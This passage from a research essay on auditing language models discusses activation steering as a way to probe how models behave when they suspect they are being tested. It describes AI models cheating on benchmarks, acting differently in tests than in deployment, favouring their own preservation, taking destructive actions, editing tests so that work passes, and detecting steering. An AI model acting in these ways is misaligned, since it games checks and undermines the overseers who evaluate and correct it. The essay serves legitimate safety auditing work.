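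Changing the starting conditions can give a rough answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark, and the model's cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%. But this measures the effect of telling the model, and its own suspicion might have a different effect.

### Whether a changed model is still the same agent

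The main objection to steering is that it creates a different model, which may do things the original would never do from any starting conditions. This is harder to answer than the similar objection about off-path histories, because a user might type an unusual history, but some patterns of activation may not correspond to any text.

In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. The auditing agent then investigated these false confessions, which helps explain why honesty steering lowered its success rate.

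Researchers can check a steering method by trying it on a model whose ordinary behaviour is already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, notes about what kind of data a program uses, more often in tests than in deployment. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it write code in tests as it would in deployment. They had computed the steering direction from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing what the model had learned. This is good evidence that steering can recover a model's ordinary behaviour, but doing so may be easier when the difference between tests and deployment was trained in and has an obvious trigger than when it emerged by itself.

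Auditors can also increase test awareness to check whether the steering works. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B hardly changed how often the model favoured its own preservation, but increasing it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The small effect of suppression therefore wasn't simply a failure of the steering tool. However, words that suggested awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's unsteered reasoning, so there may have been almost nothing to suppress.

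A third check is whether the same pattern of activation accompanies the behaviour when nobody is steering. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, steering the model with emotion-related patterns changed how often it took destructive actions, and the same patterns appeared in unsteered transcripts of such actions. The desperation pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passes this check, since it grew stronger after failed attempts before anyone amplified it. Passing the check makes it more likely that steering exaggerated a process that already occurred in the model, but it doesn't show that the process ever becomes that strong without steering.

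Steering can also have side effects. Strong changes to the activations may make a model confused or generally more compliant, and an auditor could mistake either for misalignment. *SteeringControl* (2025) offers a benchmark for measuring steering's side effects on other behaviours. As a simple additional control, an auditor can add a random direction of the same strength. If that also makes a coding agent edit its tests more often, the auditor has learned little about desperation or test awareness.

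The model might also notice the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) shows that researchers can train models to detect it. The trained models succeeded up to 95.5% of the time on concepts the training hadn't covered, with no false alarms on unsteered text. They were no better at resisting the steering, and on some measures it affected them more. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary models notice steering, but an auditor who steers a model to make it forget it is in a test can't assume the model won't notice the steering.

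For some questions, the auditor can correct for the change by weighting the altered model's replies, as Angell and colleagues did. Over a long episode, however, the weights can become too uneven to use.

The most convincing check is to find a start from which the unaltered agent does the same thing. Suppose that amplifying desperation makes a coding agent edit its tests on its first attempt. The auditor can turn the steering off and try starts that might make the agent desperate, such as an impossible task with a short deadline. If the agent edits its tests there, the original policy has produced the behaviour and the objection no longer applies. If it doesn't, the auditor still can't tell whether no such start exists or they failed to find it.
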